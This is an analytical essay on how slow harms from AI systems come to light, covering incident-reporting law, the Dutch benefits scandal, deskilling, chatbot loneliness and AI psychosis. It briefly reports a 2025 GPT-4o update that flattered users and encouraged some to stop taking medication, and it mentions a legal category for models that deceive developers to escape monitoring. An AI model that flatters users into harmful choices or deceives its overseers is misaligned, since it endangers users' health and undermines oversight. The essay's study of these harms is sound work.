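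One of their examples is a bank's loan software. A single refused applicant cannot tell whether the software discriminates, but complaints from many applicants might reveal it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority and send in 30 of the 100 complaints. That is 30 complaints per 1,000 minority applicants, against about 8 per 1,000 among the rest. The difference would justify an investigation, though it could also arise if minority applicants were more likely to complain. The calculation requires the number of applicants in each group, which the bank may have but an outside administrator may not.

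Dai and colleagues also mention an analysis of a ChatGPT forum, in which posts about using the system for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to become much more common after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Anyone tracking the posts could have seen the change almost as it happened, which makes this a rare example of public data revealing a gradual change. The posts cannot show how many users had begun to rely on ChatGPT in this way, whether the new model was the reason, or whether those users were better or worse off.

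Complaints are less useful when the user has no reason to suspect the system. A doctor who can no longer read scans unaided may not know it, and may be satisfied with the software. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) think complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI in health care. Most of them work for Google, which has an interest in how regulators treat such products, but they argue for more monitoring. They add that users' questions and expectations change as people gain experience with a system, so pre-release tests gradually become less representative. They want developers to watch for technical changes in the product and hospitals to check how safely it fits into their work.

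### Legal duties to report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring continuous observation. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority.

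The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Many of the systems with the longest histories of use could therefore stay outside the scheme.

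A separate duty in Article 55 already covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Two state laws, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, also address the most powerful models.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after the company becomes aware; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
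| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, to a suitable authority | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

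The fixed deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. This is reasonable, since nobody can report what they have not noticed, but it means a company could take ten years to recognise a harm and still report it on time. The deadlines shorten the interval between recognition and notification, which was nine days in the Philadelphia case, but they do not directly shorten the period before recognition, which was 72 days.

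Whether a gradual harm counts as an incident depends on the law. The EU definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It sets no limit on how long the harm may take. If hiring software slowly excluded older applicants over several years, in breach of equality law, the provider might well have to report it. The scan reader is a harder case because it never malfunctioned, and a doctor's loss of skill is not in itself an injury to anyone's health. If one of those doctors later missed a tumour while the system was down, a lawyer could argue that the system had indirectly led to the harm, but the provider would have to hear of the missed tumour and see the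 connection before it could report the harm.

California's definition leaves much less room. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
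- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If a chat assistant seriously harmed a thousand people one at a time over five years, that would not qualify. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which injured nobody, would not have qualified either. New York amended its law in 2026 to closely follow California's, so it has much the same gap.

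The public will see little of what companies report because California exempts the reports from its public-records law, although its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, under the same narrow definition.

The EU rules on record-keeping are also a poor fit for slow harms. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but they and the organisations that use it have to keep its automatic logs for only six months, unless its purpose or another law calls for longer. Years later, an investigator could read how the system was supposed to work but might have no record of what it did in a particular applicant's case. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code signed by several leading developers calls for records of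 serious incidents to be kept for at least five years. None of these laws requires anyone to follow the people who used a system or were subject to its decisions.

### Linking use to outcomes

In 2024 Stein and colleagues listed information that governments could request to connect these separate records. Companies that host models could report how much people use them in each industry and region, and how often the service fails. Companies that build products could report what people use them for, such as therapy or screening job applications, and to what extent the systems can operate other tools. Researchers could then compare regions or industries with different levels of use, and combine the figures with surveys and statistics on employment or income.

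Such comparisons would be better than counting news stories, but they would describe groups, not individuals. If unemployment rises fastest in the regions that use AI most, the people who lost their jobs may not have worked for the companies that adopted it, and those regions may have been changing for other reasons. The Finnish researchers avoided this problem by linking records child by child.

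Linking individuals' records would raise privacy problems that the regional figures mostly avoid. People tell chat assistants things they would not want in a government register. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their data, or analysing it in ways that conceal who they are. But volunteers might differ from other users, and concealing identities makes it harder to match a conversation with a later diagnosis. Companies may also object that usage figures would show competitors where to find customers.

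Since 2024 companies have published more about how people use their models, and legislators have passed laws requiring reports of sudden and severe events, but neither change has linked use to later outcomes. In November 2026 Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues still described tracking health outcomes as something for the long term, and warned that keeping data in separate organisations may limit monitoring. For example, when a hospital uses software to read scans, the supplier may have a log of what the software marked on each scan, while the hospital has the patients' later diagnoses. Combining these records could show how often the software was wrong, but not how well the doctors read scans without it.

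## 2013 to 2026: slow harms from automated systems and how they came to light

The Dutch tax authority itself held the records of both exposure and outcomes. From 2013 it used an automated system to score applications for childcare benefit, and it recorded which parents it accused and how much money it demanded back. Even so, the public did not learn until 2018 that the authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

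This is an established harm, because nobody seriously disputes the damage or that the tax authority's practices caused it. The evidence that AI erodes skill, deepens loneliness or triggers delusions is much weaker. Some of it is a signal, meaning a measured pattern that may have another explanation. Some of the most serious claims are still conjecture, with a plausible mechanism but no direct measurement.

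### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system as a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Officials checked high-scoring applications more closely.

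The tax authority also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that the list was in use from 2013 to 2020 and held 270,000 names, including those of minors. A news article in the AI Incident Database adds that being on the list raised a parent's risk score, and that an audit found officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". Officials' suspicions could therefore raise the score, and could also have shaped the examples the model learned from. If officials had checked parents of Turkish origin more closely than others, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have learned to rate similar parents as risky.

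The model only selected applications for checking. Officials decided which parents had committed fraud and ordered them to repay money, often thousands of euros. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law could require a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs to repay the whole benefit.

If the tax authority had picked the same number of applications at random, officials would still have ruined families over small errors, but those families would have been a cross-section of applicants. The model therefore mainly affected who came under suspicion, while officials and the law determined what happened to them afterwards.

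The evidence about whom the model picked out varies in strength. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, which relies on the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000. How strongly this figure suggests that the model singled out poor households depends on how many applicants had incomes that low. They appeared among the top scores about four times as often as chance would predict if they made up 20% of all applicants, but only about 1.4 times as often if they made up 60%.

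The finding on nationality is firmer because the Dutch data protection authority investigated how the tax authority had used the data and concluded, in *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, that this use broke the law. The tax authority should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still had about 1.4 million people recorded as dual nationals.

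Recognition was slow despite complete records because the people who could search them were the ones whose conduct was in question. Parents saw a demand for money but not the score behind it, and could not compare their case with thousands of others. The newspaper Trouw and RTL Nieuws exposed the blacklist only in 2020. A parliamentary report later found that the authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The recognition delay, counted from 2013, was about five years for the false accusations and at least seven for the blacklist.

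Official audits could also miss harm by measuring the wrong things. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Data-driven selection of tax returns by the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* (2019) praised the risk models that the same authority used for tax returns. One of them had doubled the share of checked VAT returns in which inspectors found errors, from 17% to 34%, and brought in about €60 million a year. This was not the model used for childcare benefits, but the same measures would have missed the harm there because they cover only errors found and money collected, not how officials treated the people they checked.

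A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 extended the blame well beyond the software, finding that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had whipped up hype about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The data protection authority had by then fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits and the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

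It was still hard to tell which parents had been harmed even after everyone accepted that the harm had happened. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal documents. The investigation found that at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had each received €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million, despite warnings from officials. Similarly, London's doctors reported many people who did not have encephalitis lethargica once they were alert to the disease.

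### Loss of skill

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland began using an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on or off depending on the date, so researchers could still measure how well doctors worked without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

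The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After its introduction, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The result appeared in August 2025, less than four years after the doctors first used the tool.

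A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload, rather than the tool, could explain the decline.

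The examinations with AI raise the same doubt. Earlier trials found that such tools increase detection by about eight percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided performance had changed, they should have found adenomas in about 36% of patients when using the tool. They found them in 25.3%, lower than their unaided rate before the tool was introduced. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it in those trials were already doing worse than usual.

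The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a change small enough to be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average whether or not anyone introduces a new tool.

Even if the tool caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. That seems more likely than a loss of skill, since they had an average of 28 years' experience and are very unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If the problem was attention, it might go away soon after the tool was removed.

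A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had an AI tool. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept them, and the other doctors' rates did not change significantly.

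The Polish and Japanese doctors both worked without AI in about half of their examinations, so a difference in unaided practice probably does not explain the conflicting results. Neither study covers doctors who always work with AI and would therefore have the most opportunity to lose their skills. The Japanese study also excluded novices and took place at a single centre, whose doctors may have been unusually good.

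A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In a 2026 survey of US health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians nevertheless feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. They may be right, but the survey adds little to the colonoscopy results because people are poor judges of a skill they no longer use.

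For beginners, the worry is that they never acquire the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz on the code they had written minutes earlier, the engineers with the assistant scored nearly two letter grades lower than the others. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and fixing faults).

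This trial assigned the assistant at random, so it is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy studies. But it followed people for only one session. An engineer who learns less in an hour may catch up the next week, or may rely on the assistant for years and never learn to debug. Loss of skill among experienced doctors is a signal, with one study for it and one against. The idea that a whole generation of professionals will never acquire certain skills is still conjecture.

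### Loneliness and dependence on chatbots

There is more evidence on chatbots and loneliness, but most of the randomised trials last a month or less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject the participant liked.

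On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused both changes. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those who used text.

Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, though one averaged nearly 28. The most widely quoted result is that people who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more for that reason.

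Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute altered the internal calculations of an open model to vary how much it behaved like a friend (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and talked about themselves, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

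People who talked to the warmer versions reported about six points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

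That may overstate their results. Sadness also rose with the cold versions, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People may feel some regret at the end of any pleasant routine. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. They found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from a month of regular use.

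Other researchers have found a benefit or no effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

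Two studies from 2026 followed people for about a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline, but feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Their results are stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely.

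Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who still used chatbots intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for anyone to notice in one person.

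The study also cannot show which came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being and current chatbot use. A person who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and talked to a chatbot instead. Nearly 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences, but only those the first survey had measured.

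| Study | People | Followed for | What chance decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | 21 days, with a check four weeks later | Chatbot or word games | No overall effect on loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Voice or text, and topic | Heavy users lonelier and more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | How friendly the chatbot was | More attachment, no psychosocial benefit |
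| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 | 12 months | Nothing | More use predicted loneliness on one measure but not on another |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 of 1,182 | About 12 months | Nothing | Sustained use went with slightly lower well-being |

The only studies that can identify a cause are short. Kirk and colleagues give good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase mild attachment within weeks. There is only a weak signal that chatbots make people lonelier over a year. Nobody has followed users long enough to test whether years of companionship with a chatbot change how people form relationships, so any such effect remains conjecture.

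### Delusions and crises

Psychiatrists have described individual patients whose delusions developed or worsened during long conversations with a chatbot. In such cases a doctor may be able to read the whole conversation and see whether the chatbot agreed that, for example, strangers were following the patient. This is much better evidence of exposure than a vague memory of a cold was for encephalitis lethargica, but it does not establish the cause. A person in the early stages of mania may sleep little and talk for hours, so heavy chatbot use can be a result of the illness as well as a cause. Case reports also have no comparison group and cannot show how often the problem occurs.

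In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to some 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

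The percentages are so small that even a low error rate in the detection system can change them greatly. Suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and the system catches 160 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, that adds about 500 people. The system would then flag about 660 users per million, or 0.07%, but about three-quarters of them would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. Its estimates could also be too low, because a person can be seriously ill without saying anything unusual to a chatbot.

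Even perfect detection would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's illness. In any week, some people develop psychosis or think about suicide, with or without a chatbot, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. The estimates also cover only a week at a time, and OpenAI did not report what happened to the people afterwards.

OpenAI reported that its latest model gave 65–80% fewer undesirable answers in such conversations. These figures describe the chatbot's behaviour, not the users' health, and they depend partly on judgement, since the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. If agreeing with delusions makes them worse, better answers should help, but testing that would require following the users over time.

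The case reports are a signal that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion in someone who is already vulnerable. The stronger claim, that chatbots increase the number of people who develop psychosis, is conjecture. OpenAI's estimates do not support it because they lack a background rate for comparison.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged some of them to stop taking medication. The fault was obvious because anyone could ask the same question and check the answer. Nobody needed a comparison group to see that such answers were wrong, or a long follow-up to link them to the recent update. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

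Less obvious problems lasted longer. In October 2025, clinicians compared answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 in difficult conversations with people who seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and judged that GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI announced only then, when GPT-4o had been in use for 17 months, that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

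The quick return to the old model stopped the bad advice but could not undo decisions users had already made because of it. If a user stopped taking a medicine that week and fell ill in June, a doctor would probably have blamed the relapse on the missed medicine and had no reason to ask about ChatGPT.

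## Where the precedent holds for AI and where it fails

Doctors do sometimes find out that a patient has been using a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had never been psychotic before. Her doctors read the conversations, which showed that the chatbot had warned her it could never replace him but had also encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy.

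Even this record could not establish the cause. The woman took a prescribed stimulant and had hardly slept. She recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic, with the stimulant stopped. By the time she relapsed three months later, she was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant, short of sleep again and talking extensively with the chatbot. Because these factors changed together, neither the recovery nor the relapse shows which ones mattered. ChatGPT had also switched her automatically from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

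| | Encephalitis lethargica | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | Incomplete notifications, often only the patient's memory | Detailed logs, mostly held by companies and often deleted within weeks |
| Distinctiveness of the harm | High: young people with parkinsonism, some with oculogyric crises | Mostly low: loneliness, lost skill and psychosis also occur without AI |
| Latency | Days to years, perhaps decades | Days or weeks in reported crises, unknown for slower harms |
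| Unexposed people | Probably most of the population, though no test could confirm it | A shrinking group that differs from users |
| Stability of the exposure | Symptoms changed from wave to wave | Models change within months, sometimes without the user's choice |
| Incentives to report | Doctors had a legal duty and no product to defend | Companies have a product to defend and narrow legal duties |
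| Withdrawing the cause | Impossible | Possible within days for a hosted model, but not for one that people have downloaded |

### Why AI should be easier to watch

Nobody ever found the agent that caused encephalitis lethargica, so no doctor could test whether a patient had been exposed to it. An AI system, by contrast, is a product with a name, an owner and a version number. Researchers can also run experiments that were impossible with the epidemic. They can ask the system the same question a thousand times, or randomly assign volunteers to different versions, as Kirk and colleagues did.

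Software also changes on known dates. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that when a company alters its safety filters, researchers can compare users' health before and after. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of social media posts about AI by the kind of harm they mention. Particular product releases and platform events led to surges of posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, and about grief over AI companions. This method works because people were upset soon after each event, so it would show no surge for a skill that fades over five years.

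According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, many clinicians see a minority of chatbot users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. This short latency also helps because a doctor who asks at that point can often still see the conversations.

Hospital notes are also easier to search now, whereas Main had to examine her Glasgow patients one by one. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis".

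Most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that does not by itself show that the new model was more dangerous. More than half of the 40 months searched came after the release, so a majority of cases would be expected then even at a steady rate. The number of people using ChatGPT also grew greatly over the period.

The clearest advantage in the case of AI is that a company can withdraw the suspected cause. OpenAI replaced its flattering update within days, whereas doctors could only wait for encephalitis lethargica to fade. But withdrawal can also harm users who are attached to what is removed.

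### Why it may be harder

Swedish doctors had to report encephalitis lethargica until 1953, and Karlsson and Häggström Gunfridsson could still use the early reports in 2026. A chatbot conversation from this year may be deleted within a month, and until then the company decides who may study it. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with research on drugs and pollution, where governments require reports that give independent researchers access to data.

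Outsiders therefore have to estimate even the basic numbers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They had no direct data, so they applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent to all the main chatbots in both 2024 and 2025, and multiplied it by estimated numbers of users.

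By this calculation, such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number with a bad answer rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad answer fell from 60% to about a third. Someone who saw only the number of bad answers would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, even though each conversation had probably become safer.

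The estimate is fragile because it assumes that 0.15% was right for both years and for companies that have published nothing comparable, and because it relies on OpenAI's own ratings of its models' answers. It also counts answers rather than injuries. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure rose while the rate of harm fell at only about 59%. Even so, the estimate is more informative than the AI Incident Database, where the same search found two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for almost all of the increase, and one of them reported OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

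Exposure to AI is hard to define. Encephalitis lethargica changed from one wave to the next, but a patient usually had one acute attack. A student, by contrast, may use three assistants for five years while each company replaces its model several times a year. If the student then writes badly without help, no single version is the obvious cause. Chatbots also adapt to the user, so two people who use the same one every day may have very different conversations.

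It is also hard to find unexposed people for comparison. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for advice, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether or not they use AI. A man who has never used ChatGPT may still have his insurance claim decided by AI or see a doctor who relies on it. He can serve as an unexposed control in a study of chatbots and delusions, but not in a study of AI and medical care.

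People who avoid AI also differ from those who use it. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Of those who had not finished high school, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Education is closely tied to health, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would partly compare graduates with people who left school early. Company data cannot solve this problem because they cover only users, a limitation Parikh and colleagues liken to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

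Companies have little reason to look for slow harms. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers design their tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and put off dealing with harms that "surface slowly and attribute poorly". They cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release, but that figure doesn't explain why so few companies plan it. London's doctors had no product to defend and still failed to report roughly half of the survivors the council knew of, so people overlook slow harms even when they have nothing to gain by it.

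### Ninety extra cases or a thousand

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year and it raises their risk of two illnesses, one rare and one common.

| | Rare illness | Common illness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the chatbot | 10 | 50,000 |
| Effect of the chatbot | Ten times as many | 2% more |
| Cases with the chatbot | 100 | 51,000 |
| Extra cases | 90 | 1,000 |
| Extra cases from an unrelated rise of 3% a year | Fewer than 1 | 1,500 |

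Clinicians may notice the rare illness on their own. A hospital that usually sees one case a year would see ten, as when gynaecologists in Boston saw several young women with a cancer they had rarely seen. The common illness harms eleven times as many people as the rare one, but a doctor who usually sees 50 patients with it would see 51.

For the common illness, changes in the background rate are a bigger problem than chance. A count of about 50,000 typically varies by some 220 from chance alone, so an increase of 1,000 would stand out if nothing else changed. But the background rate of many illnesses changes from year to year, as doctors diagnose more readily or the population ages. If the background rate rose by 3%, there would be 51,500 cases without the chatbot and 52,530 with it. An investigator who sees only the total knows only that cases rose by about 5%. If the background rate could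 have risen by anything from 1% to 5%, the chatbot's effect could be anything from 4% to nothing.

A comparison group would separate the two. A million similar people who did not use the chatbot would have about 51,500 cases, and the difference of 1,030 would be roughly three times what chance typically produces. With only 100,000 people in each group, the difference would shrink to about 100, which chance could easily produce. The groups would also have to be very alike, because the difference would disappear if the non-users were already 2% more prone to the illness.

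Drift on this scale does happen. The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60%, from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000. At 3% growth a year, a rate takes about 16 years to rise that much. Chatbots cannot explain most of the rise. Diagnoses by age 20 were already 74% higher among Ontarians born in 1990–1994 than among those born in 1975–1979, and the youngest of the 1990–1994 group turned 20 in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared.

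At the latest Ontario rate, a million users of that age would have about 1,000 new psychosis diagnoses a year. If chatbots caused another 90, the total would rise by 9%, about as much as it would if the background rate rose 3% a year for three years. So 90 extra cases of psychosis could go unnoticed, although the same number would be obvious for a disease as rare as the one in the first column.

This may be why clinicians' impressions differ. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* mentions Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who wrote in August 2025 of a dozen people who had been hospitalized after losing touch with reality "because of AI". John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, read the news reports and expected a wave of such patients at his own clinic but didn't see one, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience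 is evidence against a tenfold increase but not against a 9% increase. With a 9% increase, a department that admits 200 people with new psychosis a year would see 18 more, or about one every three weeks. Sakata's dozen patients don't show an increase either, because some of them might have become psychotic that year anyway.

### Once the harm has a name

The dispute over patients with no recorded attack of encephalitis lethargica began with a diagnosis that named the cause, so a doctor who used it had already decided why the patient was ill. Of the 614 patients Rogers and colleagues studied, 341 had a diagnosis such as "post-encephalitic parkinsonism" rather than encephalitis lethargica itself. By 1920 one sceptic, Hirsch, was asking, "What at the moment is not encephalitis lethargica?"

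"AI psychosis" carries the same risk. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer "AI-induced psychosis" but say that they do not mean "induced" causally, a qualification that is likely to get lost when other people use the term. They list four kinds of patient whom the label may cover:

- people with an ordinary psychotic illness whose delusions happen to be about AI;
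- vulnerable people whom stress connected with AI has tipped into psychosis;
- people with strange beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced, but who are not psychotic;
- people whose mania or depression includes delusions about AI.

Existing reports are not enough to tell these apart reliably. The subject of a delusion is poor evidence of its cause, since psychotic people have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. Oculogyric crises were much better evidence of postencephalitic parkinsonism.

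The Vanderbilt search shows how much the label could inflate a count. It found 28 patients rated as having AI psychosis, 17 whose contact with AI was neutral, and another 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. A doctor who assumed that this last group must have used one would double the number of cases, from 28 to 56. Many doctors made a similar assumption about patients with parkinsonism who could remember no attack of encephalitis. Some of the patients without documented chatbot use probably had used one, but the notes cannot show how many.

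Many people who develop psychosis will have used AI beforehand, whether or not it contributed to their illness. According to the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and these are the peak years for psychosis to begin. If 1,000 people of that age became psychotic for unrelated reasons, about 220 of them would have used AI in this way. Schwab's 1956 survey of parkinsonism had a similar problem. Estupinan and colleagues note that more than half of the patients reported having had influenza, which had also been common among people without parkinsonism.

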